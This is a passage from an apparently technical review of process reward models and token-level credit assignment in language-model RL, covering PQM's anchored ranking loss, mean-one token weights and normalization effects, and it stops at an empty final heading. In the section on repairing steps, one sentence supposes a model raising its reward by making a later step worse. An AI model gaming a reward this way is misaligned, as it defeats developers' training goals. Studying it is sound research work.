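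Li and Li first derive the order the scores should follow. They assume that a good model is much more likely to continue correctly after a correct step than to make a mistake, and that it is more likely to reach the right answer from a correct step than from a wrong one. Under these assumptions, each further correct step raises the chance of success and each further wrong step lowers it. The value of the prompt before any steps, Q₀, is slightly below the value of the first correct step and far above that of the first wrong one.

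To check this order, they took 256 solutions and had Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct complete each partial solution 32 times. The success rate was generally above 0.5 after correct steps and below 0.15 after wrong ones.

The training loss turns this order into a series of contests. If a response has n correct steps with scores c₁ to cₙ, and wrong steps with scores wⱼ, the loss is

loss = −(1/n) Σₜ log[exp(cₜ) / (Σₛ≤ₜ exp(cₛ) + Σⱼ exp(wⱼ + ζ))], for t = 0, 1, …, n

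The score c₀ is Q₀, which Li and Li set to 0 for every response. Each comparison is between a correct step's score and the scores of the earlier correct steps, the fixed zero and all the wrong steps. The loss adds the margin ζ to the wrong steps' scores, so they must be far below the correct ones before the loss becomes small. If every step is wrong, n must include c₀ as one entry, since the formula would otherwise divide by zero.

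The fixed zero matters most when the labels in a response are all the same. For two correct steps with scores of 1 and 2, the loss is 0.36, and it rises to 1.77 if both scores fall by 3. Without the zero, the loss would be 0.16 in both cases because it would depend only on the difference between the two scores, so training could put the scores of a flawless response at any level.

When every step in a response is wrong, only the comparison at t = 0 remains, and the loss is log(1 + Σⱼ exp(wⱼ + ζ)). With a margin of 4, two wrong steps with scores of −6 and −7 have a loss of 0.17. If both scores rise by 6, the loss becomes 4.33. Without the zero, there would be no correct entry to compare with the wrong steps, so the response would contribute nothing to training. In Thurstone's terms, the zero corresponds to a statement with a loading of zero, though this parallel is an inference and PQM's loss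 comes from a different statistical model of rankings.

PQM also shows how similar an anchored comparison is to an absolute score. For a response with a single correct step, its loss is log(1 + exp(−Q)), the same as the cross-entropy loss of an ordinary PRM. For a single wrong step, the two losses differ only by the margin. Cross-entropy in effect compares each step with zero separately, and PQM adds comparisons between steps. Since both have an anchor, better results from PQM than from cross-entropy can't be evidence that an anchor helps.

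PQM, too, is trained on absolute labels rather than comparative judgments. The labels come from Math-Shepherd, a dataset that marks a step as correct if at least one of several attempts to complete the solution from there reaches the right answer. All steps after the first wrong one also count as wrong. These labels determine which steps belong above zero and which belong below it, so the anchor depends on absolute information. A ranking of steps from best to worst wouldn't be enough to set the anchor, because it wouldn't show where the errors begin.

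### Choosing among 128 answers

Li and Li tested PQM by using it to choose among 128 solutions to each problem in MATH500. They gave each solution the score of its lowest-scoring step and kept the solution with the highest score. The table shows the percentage of problems solved for each of the three models that wrote solutions. All the PRMs in the table started from the same 7-billion-parameter model and used the same training data.

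| Model writing the solutions | Single attempt | Cross-entropy | PQM, margin 2 | PQM, margin 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MetaMath-Mistral-7B | 24.4 | 42.0 | 41.2 | 44.6 |
| MuggleMath-13B | 18.4 | 37.0 | 35.0 | 39.0 |
| Llama-3-70B-Instruct | 37.4 | 39.8 | 51.4 | 47.8 |

The headline improvement, from 39.8% to 51.4% for Llama-3-70B-Instruct, uses a margin of 2, at which PQM does slightly worse than cross-entropy for the other two models. With a margin of 4, PQM does better than cross-entropy for all three, by 2.6, 2.0 and 8.0 points. With only 500 problems, differences of 2 or 3 points could be due to chance.

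The gap is also large partly because the cross-entropy PRM did worse with more solutions to choose from. It solved 43.6% of the problems when choosing among 8 of Llama's solutions but only 39.8% when choosing among 128, so the additional solutions must have included wrong ones that it scored too highly. PQM with a margin of 2 improved from 47.6% to 51.4% over the same range. On GSM-Plus, a set of easier problems, PQM led by 1.2 to 4.3 points when choosing among 128 solutions, for all three models and at both margins.

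Li and Li tried other margins in separate training runs, leaving out longer solutions to save time. The figures are again percentages of MATH500 problems solved with 128 solutions.

| Margin | MetaMath-Mistral-7B | MuggleMath-13B | Llama-3-70B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 36.4 | 28.0 | 46.6 |
| 2 | 43.8 | 37.4 | 50.4 |
| 4 | 44.6 | 37.4 | 48.2 |
| 8 | 44.6 | 38.8 | 46.0 |
| 16 | 39.2 | 35.0 | 39.0 |

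For the two smaller models, ranking without a margin scores well below cross-entropy's results in the main experiment. The loss therefore needs to separate correct steps from wrong ones by a clear distance as well as order them. If the margin is too large, comparisons with wrong steps dominate and the PRM learns less about the order of the correct ones.

When the loss also ranked the wrong steps against each other, scores were 2 to 4 points lower at a margin of 4. Li and Li attribute this to unreliable labels, since the dataset automatically marks every step after the first error as wrong.

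PQM also worked well in beam search, where a PRM repeatedly scores partial solutions and the search keeps the best few. When the search kept eight at a time, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model solved 31.6% of MATH500 problems with PQM and 26.4% with cross-entropy, while Eurus-7b-sft solved 29.2% and 24.2%. But ranking didn't reduce the amount of training data needed. When PRMs were trained on half of the data or less, the solutions they chose from 128 candidates were correct less often than a single attempt, with either loss and for all three models in the main experiment.

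### A second test of the loss

Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2025) test the same loss more broadly in *The Bidirectional Process Reward Model*. Their method, BiPRM, scores each solution once with the steps in order and once reversed, then combines the two scores. They trained BiPRMs and, for comparison, ordinary PRMs that read only from left to right, using cross-entropy, squared error and PQM's ranking loss at a margin of 4 for both types.

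The experiments covered all 18 combinations of three base models, three models writing solutions and two sets of problems. The ordinary PRM did better with the ranking loss than with cross-entropy in 17 of them, but better than with squared error in only 11. The table shows the average accuracy over all 18, for choices among 8 to 128 solutions.

| PRM | Cross-entropy | Squared error | Ranking loss |
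|---|---|---|---|
| Left to right | 41.7 | 44.3 | 44.5 |
| Both directions | 46.7 | 47.7 | 47.5 |

Squared error trains the PRM to match absolute labels of 1 and 0, and it does about as well as the ranking loss, so the ranking loss's advantage over cross-entropy can't show that comparisons are better than absolute scores in general. Squared error had done much worse in Li and Li's experiments, where it scored 38.0% with 128 solutions from Llama-3-70B-Instruct. Which loss does best also depends on the base model. Among left-to-right PRMs, the ranking loss did best with the smallest model, with 1 billion parameters, and squared error did best with the largest, with 7 billion.

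The large gain for Llama's solutions also did not reappear under similar conditions. Using a DeepSeek-Math-7B base model on MATH500, Zhang and colleagues found that left-to-right PRMs averaged 40.6 with ranking and 40.2 with cross-entropy. Li and Li reported averages of 47.8 and 41.8 at the same margin. Both papers used the same training dataset and candidate solutions, but their implementations may differ. The formula that Zhang and colleagues print starts with the first correct step instead of the zero, so responses with no correct steps would produce no loss.

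Zhang and colleagues also tested how well the PRMs find the first wrong step, using ProcessBench and a base model with 1.5 billion parameters. The scores below are for left-to-right PRMs and combine accuracy on flawed solutions with accuracy on flawless ones.

| Problems | Cross-entropy | Squared error | Ranking loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 37.8 | 50.7 | 43.0 |
| MATH | 37.7 | 21.1 | 28.6 |
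| OlympiadBench | 13.3 | 8.1 | 9.5 |
| Omni-MATH | 26.0 | 5.4 | 14.0 |

Here the ranking loss beats cross-entropy only on GSM8K, the easiest set. Finding an error requires a cutoff below which a step counts as wrong, whereas choosing the best of several solutions does not. A single cutoff may not suit both easy and hard problems. But this can't be the whole explanation, because squared error uses absolute labels and does even worse on the three harder sets.

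### A different zero for every prompt

PQM sets Q₀ to 0 for every prompt, but that zero doesn't always represent the same chance of success. In Li and Li's theorem, Q₀ is the value of the prompt before the first step, so it should be high for an easy problem and low for a hard one. Fixing it at 0 makes the loss simpler to compute, but the scores are then best read as progress from each prompt's own starting point.

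Suppose a model has a 90% chance of solving one problem (a logit of 2.2) and a 10% chance of solving another (a logit of −2.2). If a step in each solution scores 1 relative to this starting point, the logits rise to 3.2 and −1.2, and the chances of success to 96% and 23%. The two steps get the same score, although the first solution will almost certainly succeed and the second will probably fail.

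This doesn't affect a choice between solutions to the same problem, since they share a starting point and adding it to every score wouldn't change their order, so PQM can work in best-of-n sampling and beam search. The flaw does affect decisions that compare problems, such as which ones need more attempts. A questionnaire would have a similar flaw if its anchor statement meant different things to different people.

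The margin makes the scores even harder to interpret as probabilities. Consider a one-step response that is equally likely to be right or wrong, given the information the PRM has. With a margin of 4, the average loss is lowest at a score of −2, which corresponds to a probability of 0.12 instead of 0.5. Uncertain steps therefore get low scores even if the prompt's starting point really is 0.

An algebra solution from Li and Li shows both the strength of PQM and this weakness. The first three steps are correct, and the fourth has a sign error. PQM gives the correct steps scores from −0.31 to −0.05, then −5.4 at the error and still lower scores afterwards. The cross-entropy PRM's probabilities decline gradually, from 0.85 just before the error to 0.63 at the error and 0.40 at the end. PQM marks the error far more clearly, but it scores the correct steps slightly below zero when they are supposed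 to be above it.

Developers could give each training prompt its own starting value by having a model attempt the problem several times and converting its success rate to a logit. Math-Shepherd's labels already come from repeated completions, so this would require little extra computation. The PRM would then have to learn how hard each problem is, as a critic does. The starting values would also depend on which model made the attempts. The margin would still distort the probabilities, so the scores would also need calibrating.

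## Whether sharing out a fixed total changes what is learned

Dividing the same total credit differently among tokens changes the training update, because training multiplies each token's share by that token's gradient, and different tokens' gradients point in different directions. Relative weights may therefore not avoid the problems of calibration and anchoring, even though the outcome reward sets the total.

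### The weighted gradient

Let hₜ be the gradient of token t's log-probability, which is the direction that makes the token more likely. For a response with T tokens and advantage A, the expected updates with equal weights and with mean-one weights wₜ are

g = E[(A/T) Σₜ hₜ]

g_w = E[(A/T) Σₜ wₜhₜ]

Nguyen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Privileged Likelihood is not Automatically Value*, subtract one from the other:

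g_w − g = E[(A/T) Σₜ (wₜ − 1)hₜ]

The terms wₜ − 1 add up to zero because the weights average 1, but the whole sum usually isn't zero, since each term multiplies a different vector.

Their counterexample has two independent choices, v₁ and v₂. Each is 1 or 0 with equal probability, and each has its own parameter. The advantage is v₁ + v₂ − 1, and the gradient for each choice is vₜ − 1/2. The weights are 2 − ε and ε, with ε between 0 and 1, so they are positive and average 1.

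| v₁, v₂ | Advantage | Gradients | Update with equal weights | Update with weights 2 − ε and ε |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1 | 1 | 1/2, 1/2 | 1/4, 1/4 | (2 − ε)/4, ε/4 |
| 1, 0 | 0 | 1/2, −1/2 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| 0, 1 | 0 | −1/2, 1/2 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| 0, 0 | −1 | −1/2, −1/2 | 1/4, 1/4 | (2 − ε)/4, ε/4 |
| Average | 0 | 0, 0 | 1/8, 1/8 | (2 − ε)/8, ε/8 |

If ε is 0.1, the first parameter's expected update is 19 times the second's, although both choices matter equally. This turns the update by about 42 degrees, but it still improves both choices, so in this example the weights slow part of the learning without changing the final result.

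*From Visual Affinity to Learning Credit in Multimodal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) splits the weighted update for a response into two parts:

(1/T) Σₜ wₜgₜ = w̄ḡ + (1/T) Σₜ (wₜ − w̄)(gₜ − ḡ)

Here gₜ is token t's gradient, and w̄ and ḡ are averages over the response. The first part depends on how much the response counts as a whole. Mean-one weights make w̄ equal to 1, so this part is the same as with equal weights. The method's entire effect comes from the second part, the covariance between the weights and the gradients. Mean-one weights that didn't change the update would be useless, and Nguyen and colleagues accept that changing the update can help. They object to treating a preserved total as proof that the change is safe.

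The table lists what positive mean-one weights preserve, before any later clipping or rescaling.

| Property | Preserved? |
|---|---|
| The sign of each token's advantage | Yes |
| Zero credit for every token when the response's advantage is zero | Yes |
| The total advantage across the response | Yes |
| A zero average advantage at each position across responses to a prompt | No |
| The expected gradient | No |
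| A guarantee that the update follows the gradient of some objective | No, if the weights depend on the response or the model |

The fourth row limits the argument for PGPO, which weights tokens by how much they depend on an image and rescales the weights so that GRPO's average advantage stays at zero. This holds for whole responses but not for individual token positions. For example, if two responses have advantages of +1 and −1, and their third tokens have weights of 1.5 and 0.5, the average advantage at the third token is (1.5 − 0.5)/2 = 0.5.

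*From Visual Affinity* warns that even if a token's advantage stays positive, the token may not become more likely, because all tokens share the model's parameters.

### Redistribution with a guarantee

Reinforcement learning has methods that move rewards around without changing the goal. Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell proved in 1999 that potential-based shaping is one of them. A developer chooses a potential Φ, which assigns a number to every state, and adds a reward for each step from state s to state s′:

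F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

The discount factor γ sets the weight given to later rewards. Adding F never changes which policy is best, and no other function of the states and action has this guarantee in every environment. The potential must depend only on the state, which for a language model is the text so far, and it must be zero once the response has ended.

The reason is easiest to see when γ is 1, because each token then gets credit for all rewards from that point on, and most of the potentials cancel. Suppose the potential is 0.5 for the prompt, 0.8 after the first token and 0 after the second, which completes a correct answer with a reward of 1. The added rewards are 0.3 and −0.8. The first token's credit is 1 + 0.3 − 0.8 = 0.5, and the second's is 1 − 0.8 = 0.2. Each credit is the outcome reward minus the potential just before the token. The model's choice of token can't affect that earlier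 potential, so the potential acts as a baseline and drops out of the expected gradient.

RUDDER, a method that Jose Arjona-Medina and colleagues introduced in 2019, replaces a delayed reward with earlier ones. It trains a network to predict the final return from the sequence so far, and rewards each step by the change in the prediction. The best policies stay the same if the new rewards in every episode add up to the original return. Ideally, each reward also equals the true change in the expected return. A token that raises the chance of a correct answer from 0.5 to 0.8 then gets a reward of 0.3, and can be judged by that reward without looking at what other tokens received.

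Mean-one weights keep the total fixed, as RUDDER does, but lack its other features. They multiply an advantage instead of creating a series of rewards, so a token never gets credit for the later rewards it led to. They also give every token in a response the same sign, whereas RUDDER can reward a good step in a failed attempt. Nguyen and colleagues point out that whether two ways of assigning credit give the same gradient depends on the tokens' gradients as well as the total.

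Dividing the reward can also bias the gradient. PPO credits a token only with the rewards from that point on, which introduces no bias if the token couldn't have affected the earlier rewards. RED meets this condition because each reward depends only on the text up to the token that receives it. Attention-based credit takes its weights from scoring the complete response, so a later token can change the rewards of earlier ones, and PPO's expected updates are no longer exact.

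### Weights that depend on later tokens

A weight does less harm if it is fixed before the model chooses the token. It then depends only on the preceding text, sₜ, so it comes outside the average:

E[A · w(sₜ) · hₜ | sₜ] = w(sₜ) · E[A · hₜ | sₜ]

The expected contribution from each choice changes in size but not direction, as if some positions had a higher learning rate than others. Nguyen and colleagues' counterexample is of this kind. The combined update can change direction, but each choice's expected contribution still favors the better tokens.

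Normalizing over the whole response removes this protection. Suppose a two-token response starts with X or Y equally often, and the answer is correct 60% of the time after X and 50% of the time after Y. With a reward of 1 for a correct answer, the average reward is 0.55, so the advantage is 0.45 for correct answers and −0.55 for wrong ones. Every token has a raw score of 1, except the second token in correct responses that start with X, which has a raw score of 3. Normalization gives the first token a weight of 2 × 1/(1 + 3) = 0.5 in those responses and 1 in all others.

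| First token | Correct answers | Average advantage with equal weights | Average advantage with normalized weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 60% | 0.050 | −0.085 |
| Y | 50% | −0.050 | −0.050 |

Equal weights make X more likely. Normalized weights make it less likely, even though X is the better choice and its own score never changes. The raw scores would have updated the first token correctly.

This reversal happens only when the scores have an unfavorable relationship to success, and it's unclear how often that occurs. But the weights in current methods do depend on later tokens. In theory, the preceding text alone determines PGPO's visual dependence. In practice, Ye and colleagues estimate it from the token the model wrote, then rescale it using the lowest and highest scores in the response. PEPO, which weights tokens by their similarity to the image, also rescales over the whole response,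 and its scores tend to be higher in correct responses.

### Less noise in exchange for bias

*ARCA* accepts that the weights bias the gradient but argues that a model may still learn faster from less noisy updates. It adds that critic models are biased too, because they are hard to train on partial text. Developers already accept a similar tradeoff when they normalize advantages over a batch, which *Deep Reinforcement Learning* notes changes the exact direction of the gradient but often improves training.

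Equal-weight GRPO isn't a perfectly unbiased standard either. *GradAlign* (2026) shows that dividing by a group's standard deviation can change the direction of the expected gradient when rewards take more than two values. Suppose a model picks each of three answers equally often, the answers have rewards of 0, 0.1 and 1, and each group has two responses. The true gradient makes the middle answer less likely, because 0.1 is below the average of 0.37. After the division, the update depends only on which response scored higher. The middle answer is the higher-scoring one as often as it is the lower-scoring one, so its expected update is zero.

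The strongest argument for token weights is that they can reduce the noise from tokens that don't affect the outcome. The expected update from these tokens is zero, so a weight fixed in advance can shrink their updates without adding bias. But if all tokens have equally noisy and unrelated gradients, uneven weights with a mean of one always increase the noise, because the average squared weight is 1 plus the variance of the weights. In the earlier four-token example, PGPO's weights would double the noise.

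The weights therefore have to favor less noisy tokens, or strengthen the useful part of the update more than they increase the noise. *ARCA* describes weighting by surprise as emphasizing high-variance decisions, which would tend to add noise. In its experiment, weighting by surprise did much worse than equal weights.

Ye and colleagues offer a proof that PGPO reduces noise. If tokens that depend little on the image have weights of at most ε, their contribution to the average squared gradient is multiplied by at most ε². But Ye and colleagues assume that a response's advantage is independent of its tokens' gradients. If that were true, the expected update would be zero, so the proof can't show that PGPO keeps the useful part of the gradient. They also treat the weights of image-dependent tokens as close to 1, when PGPO can raise them well above 2.

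### Token scores that hurt and helped

Nguyen and colleagues tested token scores from on-policy self-distillation, in which a model scores its own responses using information available only during training. They trained gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight OpenAI model, on mathematics problems. For each response, a second model wrote a helpful explanation and a plausible but wrong one. A token's score was its log-probability given the helpful explanation minus its log-probability given the wrong one. The table shows average accuracy over four attempts at AIME 2025.

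| How the token score entered training | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Not used (outcome only) | 64.2 |
| Added, with less influence where the model was confident | 33.9 |
| Added, with extreme scores clipped | 27.5 |
| Added, with both changes | 30.0 |
| Added, with a full penalty for drifting from a reference model | 24.2 |
| Added, with a partial penalty | 25.0 |

All five versions did far worse than outcome-only training, and their scores didn't track success. Averaged over a response, the score separated correct from wrong answers with a ROC-AUC of 0.505, about the level of chance. A separate judge model with the same inputs picked the better solution in 51 of 54 valid comparisons, so the explanations did contain useful information. Unfinished answers don't explain the five versions' low accuracy, since at most 4.2% of their responses were cut off, compared with 23.3% for outcome-only training.

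The three versions without a drift penalty never reversed the sign of the outcome advantage and added nothing when it was zero. Mean-one weights preserve both of these properties, among others, but the three versions' accuracy still fell by about half or more. Each version was trained only once, but the differences are much too large for the choice of test problems to explain.

The same approach looked much better in biology. Nguyen and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B with the correct answer as the extra information and tested it on 50 held-out questions. Over 100 training steps, accuracy rose from 31.5% to 58.3% without written reasoning and from 26.3% to 54.3% with it. The scores tracked success well, with ROC-AUCs of 0.924 and 0.813. But there was no outcome-only run, so training with the scores may not have been better than training on outcomes alone. The model, task and type of hint also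 differed from the AIME experiment.

Neither experiment isolates the effect of normalization, because none of the runs multiplied an advantage by weights that average one. The AIME versions added scores to the advantage, with or without a penalty based on KL divergence (a measure of how far two sets of probabilities differ). The biology runs trained the model to match the predictions it made when given the answer. The results are evidence that a score should track success before developers use it as credit, however they scale it.

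### Removing the normalization

Ye and colleagues come closer to testing this by removing PGPO's final rescaling, so the weights no longer average 1. The figures are Qwen2.5-VL-3B's accuracy on two visual reasoning tests.

| Version | MathVerse | MMMU-Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 58.76 | 27.20 |
| PGPO without the final rescaling | 60.18 | 28.10 |
| PGPO | 62.06 | 29.33 |

Rescaling the weights to a mean of one accounts for more than half of PGPO's gain on both tests. This supports mean-one weights, but the comparison doesn't show what happens when the raw level of the scores is kept, because both versions of PGPO first rescale visual dependence to run from 0 to 1 within each response. The version without the final step gives more credit to responses whose scores cluster near the top of their own range, though there is no reason to favor them.

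Li and colleagues removed the 0-to-1 rescaling from PEPO but kept the softmax that makes the weights average 1. Accuracy on Geometry3K fell from 22.80 to 21.91 on the validation set and rose from 26.81 to 26.93 on the test set. However, their main results give 21.91 and 27.27 for the complete method, so its scores differ between the two reports by at least as much as they changed when the rescaling was removed. The experiment therefore shows no clear effect in either direction.

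*Hidden States Know Where Reasoning Diverges* (2026) makes the most direct comparison. It tests SHEAR, which weights spans of a response by distances between the model's hidden states. The standard version divides these distances by an average over the whole group of responses, so some responses get more total weight than others. A second version normalizes each response separately. Both clearly beat GRPO on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, and the paper attributes the gains mainly to differences within a response, with differences between responses playing a complementary role. This is good evidence that relative weights can produce most of the gain, at least for this signal.

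Other experiments keep the weights and change which tokens get them. Shuffling a response's weights at random makes the covariance part of the update zero on average but leaves the weights just as uneven. When Hu and colleagues did this with Qwen3-14B-Base, the results were worse than GRPO's on all four measures, with the largest drop from 37.39 to 32.62. This would be explained by the shuffled weights adding variance without any useful signal. In *TIDE* (2026), random weights with the same variance as the method's own did no better than equal weights, and neither did giving more weight to later tokens. The benefit of uneven weights therefore depends on which tokens get them.

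### An experiment that would settle the question

*CreditFilter* (2026) points out that ranking tokens within a response moves credit inside that response, while ranking them across a batch also moves credit between responses. A decisive experiment would separate these effects by comparing four versions that use the same raw token scores and differ only in normalization.

| Version | Weight of each token | Differs within a response? | Differs between responses? |
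|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 1 | No | No |
| Within-response | Score divided by the response's mean | Yes | No |
| Response level | Response's mean divided by the batch mean | No | Yes |
| Batch | Score divided by the batch mean | Yes | Yes |

A fifth version would test whether it matters that the weights depend on later tokens. It would score each token from the preceding text alone and divide by an average from earlier batches, so that each weight is fixed before the model chooses the token. Training with shuffled weights would show how much the added noise harms learning.

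Before any training, researchers could measure bias and noise on one saved model. They would sample enough responses to estimate the ordinary gradient precisely, then record how far the direction of each version's average update differs from it and how much individual updates vary. They would then train every version several times from different random seeds. Each version would need its own learning rate, because otherwise a difference in update size could look like a benefit of better credit assignment. Both the measurements and the training runs should include one score that tracks success and one that doesn't.

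If the within-response version learned as well as the batch version, training wouldn't need the level of those scores. If weights fixed in advance did clearly better, that would mean that dependence on later tokens does real damage. The defenders' reply would hold up if within-response weights changed the direction of the average update and still produced a more accurate model than equal weights did.

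## When scores must be comparable between responses

Relative weights can work well in training but be useless for deciding which of two responses to keep. In training, the advantage sets the overall level of the signal for each response. A system that picks a response, decides when to stop a search or filters a dataset may have only the scores.

No published work appears to apply ipsative scoring to reward signals, so the parallels below between questionnaires and rewards are inferences. *Large Language Model Psychometrics* (2025), a review, lists reward design among the possible uses of psychometrics but describes such work as still at an early stage. The closest study is *Quantifying and Mitigating Socially Desirable Responding in LLMs* (Okada, Furukawa and Bunji, 2026), in which nine language models answered personality questionnaires. The models played 50 invented people and answered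 either honestly or to make the best possible impression. When they tried to impress, their ratings shifted strongly toward desirable traits, but the shift was much smaller when they compared pairs of equally desirable statements. Okada and colleagues scored these comparisons with a Thurstonian model because traditional scoring would have produced ipsative scores. However, the models in this study were answering a test rather than marking one as a reward model does.

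### Which distortions carry over

Brown and Maydeu-Olivares describe four distortions in questionnaires. All except the distortion in reliability follow from arithmetic that holds for any set of numbers with a fixed total.

If every response has exactly three steps, and their scores are normalized into shares that sum to one, the covariances between the shares and a correct final answer must sum to zero. Unless all three are zero, at least one is negative, which makes that step look harmful even if better work at every step makes success more likely. A researcher who checked normalized scores against outcomes could therefore reject a good PRM. If the shares had equal variances, their average correlation with one another would also be −0.5, even in responses whose steps tend to be all good or all bad.

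Relative scoring is less reliable because an error in one score affects the others. If a PRM scores one sound step too low, the shares of all the other steps rise.

### Repairing, splitting and failing

Suppose a PRM gives the three steps of a response 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1. Dividing by the sum gives shares of 0.474, 0.474 and 0.053. If the model then repairs the third step so that it also scores 0.9, every share becomes 0.333. The first two steps each lose 30% of their share, although their text is unchanged. This is a defensible way to divide credit, since three sound steps should get equal credit, but it is the wrong way to measure how good the first step is. If a developer rewarded a model for the share of its first step, the model could increase the reward by making the third step worse.

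Softmax shares have the same problem. *Technical Manual for Toolkit for Confidence-Corpus Consistency, Corpus Absorption and Rule Learning* (2026) avoids it in its arithmetic tests by scoring every model against the same 35 candidate answers. Responses can't share a set of segments like this because each response has its own.

Shares also depend on how many segments a response has. If every step scores 0.9, each step gets a share of 0.333 in a three-step response and 0.1 in a ten-step response. A rule that kept steps with shares above 0.2 would keep every step of the shorter response and none of the longer one. Mean-one weights fix this particular problem, because every step in both responses gets a weight of 1.

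The weights still depend on where one segment ends and the next begins. If the first step of the response with scores of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1 is split into two halves that each score 0.9, the shares become 0.321, 0.321, 0.321 and 0.036. The two halves together get 0.643 of the credit, up from 0.474 for the undivided step, and the faulty step's share falls by about a third. Counting each segment in proportion to its length would prevent this, because each half would count as half a step and together they would get 0.474 again.

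If the original response fails and its advantage is −1, mean-one weights give its steps −1.42, −1.42 and −0.16, so the step that probably caused the failure gets the smallest penalty. This happens because multiplying a measure of quality by a negative advantage penalizes better steps more. It would happen without normalization too, since multiplying the raw scores by −1 gives −0.9, −0.9 and −0.1.

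Weights that measure importance avoid the mistake. If the three steps account for 10%, 10% and 80% of the outcome, their mean-one weights are 0.3, 0.3 and 2.4. The third step then gets most of the blame, and it would have gotten most of the credit if the response had succeeded. A developer who has only quality scores can multiply them by the advantage before the softmax, as Hu and colleagues do with their scores. At a temperature of 1, the three steps then receive −0.71, −0.71 and −1.58.

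### Why rubrics fit the comparison better than steps

A conscientiousness scale measures the same trait in everyone who takes the test, but the third step of one solution may set up an equation while the third step of another checks the answer. A correlation between second and third steps therefore means little. Solutions also differ in their number of steps. In training, the outcome reward may restore the overall level that normalization removes. For these reasons, the psychometric results are a better guide to what information normalized step scores lack than to how much harm those scores do in training.

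A rubric is a list of criteria for judging responses to a prompt, such as whether a medical answer mentions a dangerous drug interaction, and a judge applies the same criteria to every response. Suppose a rubric has five criteria worth one point each, and one response meets all five while another meets two. If each point is divided by the total the response earned, each criterion met is worth 0.2 in the first response and 0.5 in the second, so the worse response gets more for each criterion it meets. If each point is divided by the points available, the responses score 1.0 and 0.4. *RAR²* (2026), which describes a method for dropping criteria that a judge applies inconsistently, divides by the points available so that rewards are comparable across prompts with different rubrics. It drops the same criteria for every response to a prompt.

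A score of 0.4 on a demanding rubric can still represent better work than 0.6 on an easy one. Yazdani, Souri and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory*, treat criteria as test questions that differ in difficulty, b, and in how sharply they separate good responses from poor ones, a. A response of quality z meets a criterion with probability

P = Φ[a(z − b)]

The reward is the most likely value of z given all the judge's verdicts and a bell-curve prior. Meeting one more criterion always raises the reward if the other verdicts and the criteria's parameters stay the same, so fixing one part of a response can't make its other parts look worse.

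Training Qwen3.5-4B with this reward led to a score 1.7 points higher than training with ordinary weighted points, with one run for each. The difficulty model also predicted a hidden verdict from the others better than their average did, with a ROC-AUC of 0.795 compared with 0.693. But when Yazdani and colleagues looked at one criterion at a time, both methods scored 0.658, so the model had mostly learned which criteria are hard, not a better way to tell responses apart. Its quality scale also applies to only one rubric at a time, so a z of 1 on two prompts needn't mean the responses are equally good.

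Relative weights don't always produce a relative score. Montero, Jurczyk and Dhingra (2026), in *RVPO*, standardize each of M criteria across the responses to a prompt and combine a response's standardized scores Zⱼ into an advantage:

A = −(1/k) log[(1/M) Σⱼ exp(−kZⱼ)]

A small increase in one criterion's score raises the advantage A by that increase times a weight. The weights add up to 1 in every response, and the weakest criterion has the largest weight. If every score rises by 1, A also rises by 1, so A preserves differences in the overall level of the scores. With k at 1, scores of 2 and −2 give an A of −1.33, while two scores of 0 give an A of 0, although the simple average is 0 in both cases.

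Montero and colleagues trained each version five times and tested it on medical questions. At 14 billion parameters, the best checkpoints averaged 0.254, compared with 0.207 for GDPO, which averages the standardized criteria. By the end of training, the gap had widened to 0.217 against 0.042. At 3 billion parameters, the best checkpoints scored almost the same.

### Picking, searching, stopping and filtering

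Applying the same increasing function to every response's score doesn't change which response scores highest. Park and colleagues point out that best-of-n and beam search therefore don't need calibrated scores. This holds when the function is applied to the score of a whole or partial response, but if that score is an average over steps, transforming the step scores can change the order. For example, step scores of 0.9 and 0.1 have a higher average than two scores of 0.45, but after taking square roots the averages are 0.63 and 0.67. The order doesn't change if solutions are ranked by their lowest step score, which is one reason to rank them that way.

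Normalizing each response separately is riskier because it applies a different function to each one. Suppose one response has step scores of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.6, and another has 0.2 for all three steps. Dividing each score by its response's total makes the lowest score 0.25 in the first response and 0.33 in the second, so a system that ranks responses by their weakest step would choose the worse one. Ranking by the average normalized score would give a tie.

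| Use | Same increasing function for all responses | A different constant for each prompt | Normalization within each response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-n | Same choice | Same choice | Choice can change |
| Beam search | Same choice | Same choice | Choice can change |
| Stopping at a threshold | Same decision if the threshold also changes | Decision can change | Decision can change |
| Keeping the best 30% of a dataset | Same selection | Selection can change | Selection can change |
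| GRPO training | Advantages can change | Same advantages | Needs another signal for the level |

Relative scores are also difficult to use in beam search, which compares unfinished responses. A step's share of the total score changes each time the model writes another step, and some normalizations need the highest and lowest scores in the finished response, which aren't available during the search.

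Park and colleagues want PRMs to indicate when a model should backtrack, say "I don't know" or pass a problem to a more capable model. A rule such as "give up if the chance of success is below 5%" needs an actual probability, not just a correct ranking of steps. If scores are shares that sum to 1, a score of 0.05 could belong to a hopeless step or to one of 20 equally good steps.

### Raw scores in TOPReward

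The robotics method TOPReward has a raw score and a rescaled one. The raw score, the log-probability of "True", depends only on what has already happened, so a robot could use it as a reward while still working. Chen and colleagues use the rescaled score for progress curves but not for the online reward, because it requires the minimum and maximum of the whole attempt.

In one experiment with 150 successful attempts, the average raw reward was −1.68 with the correct instruction and −5.04 with an instruction from a different task. The rescaling would discard this difference, because it makes any curve with some variation run from 0 to about 1, whether or not the instruction matches the video.

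The score for detecting success is only partly absolute, however. Half of it is the average margin between "True" and "False" late in the attempt minus the average margin early on. The subtraction cancels any constant added to every margin in an attempt but keeps the size of the increase. The other half comes from a direct question about the complete video, so it keeps the constant.

Chen and colleagues use changes in the raw reward for training too. When a robot learns from recorded demonstrations, each step gets the weight

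min[exp(0.2 × change in reward), 2]

A rise of 1 gives a weight of 1.22, and a rise of about 3.5 or more gives the maximum of 2. The weights don't have to add up to a fixed total, so a demonstration with steady progress can count for more overall than one in which the robot gets stuck. Over six tasks with ten trials each, robots trained with the weights achieved the equivalent of 40.7 full completions, compared with 28.7 for robots trained on the same demonstrations without them. The robots trained with the weights did better on all six tasks. No version used rescaled rewards, so the experiment doesn't show how much the raw scale contributed.

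### Ranking failures against failures

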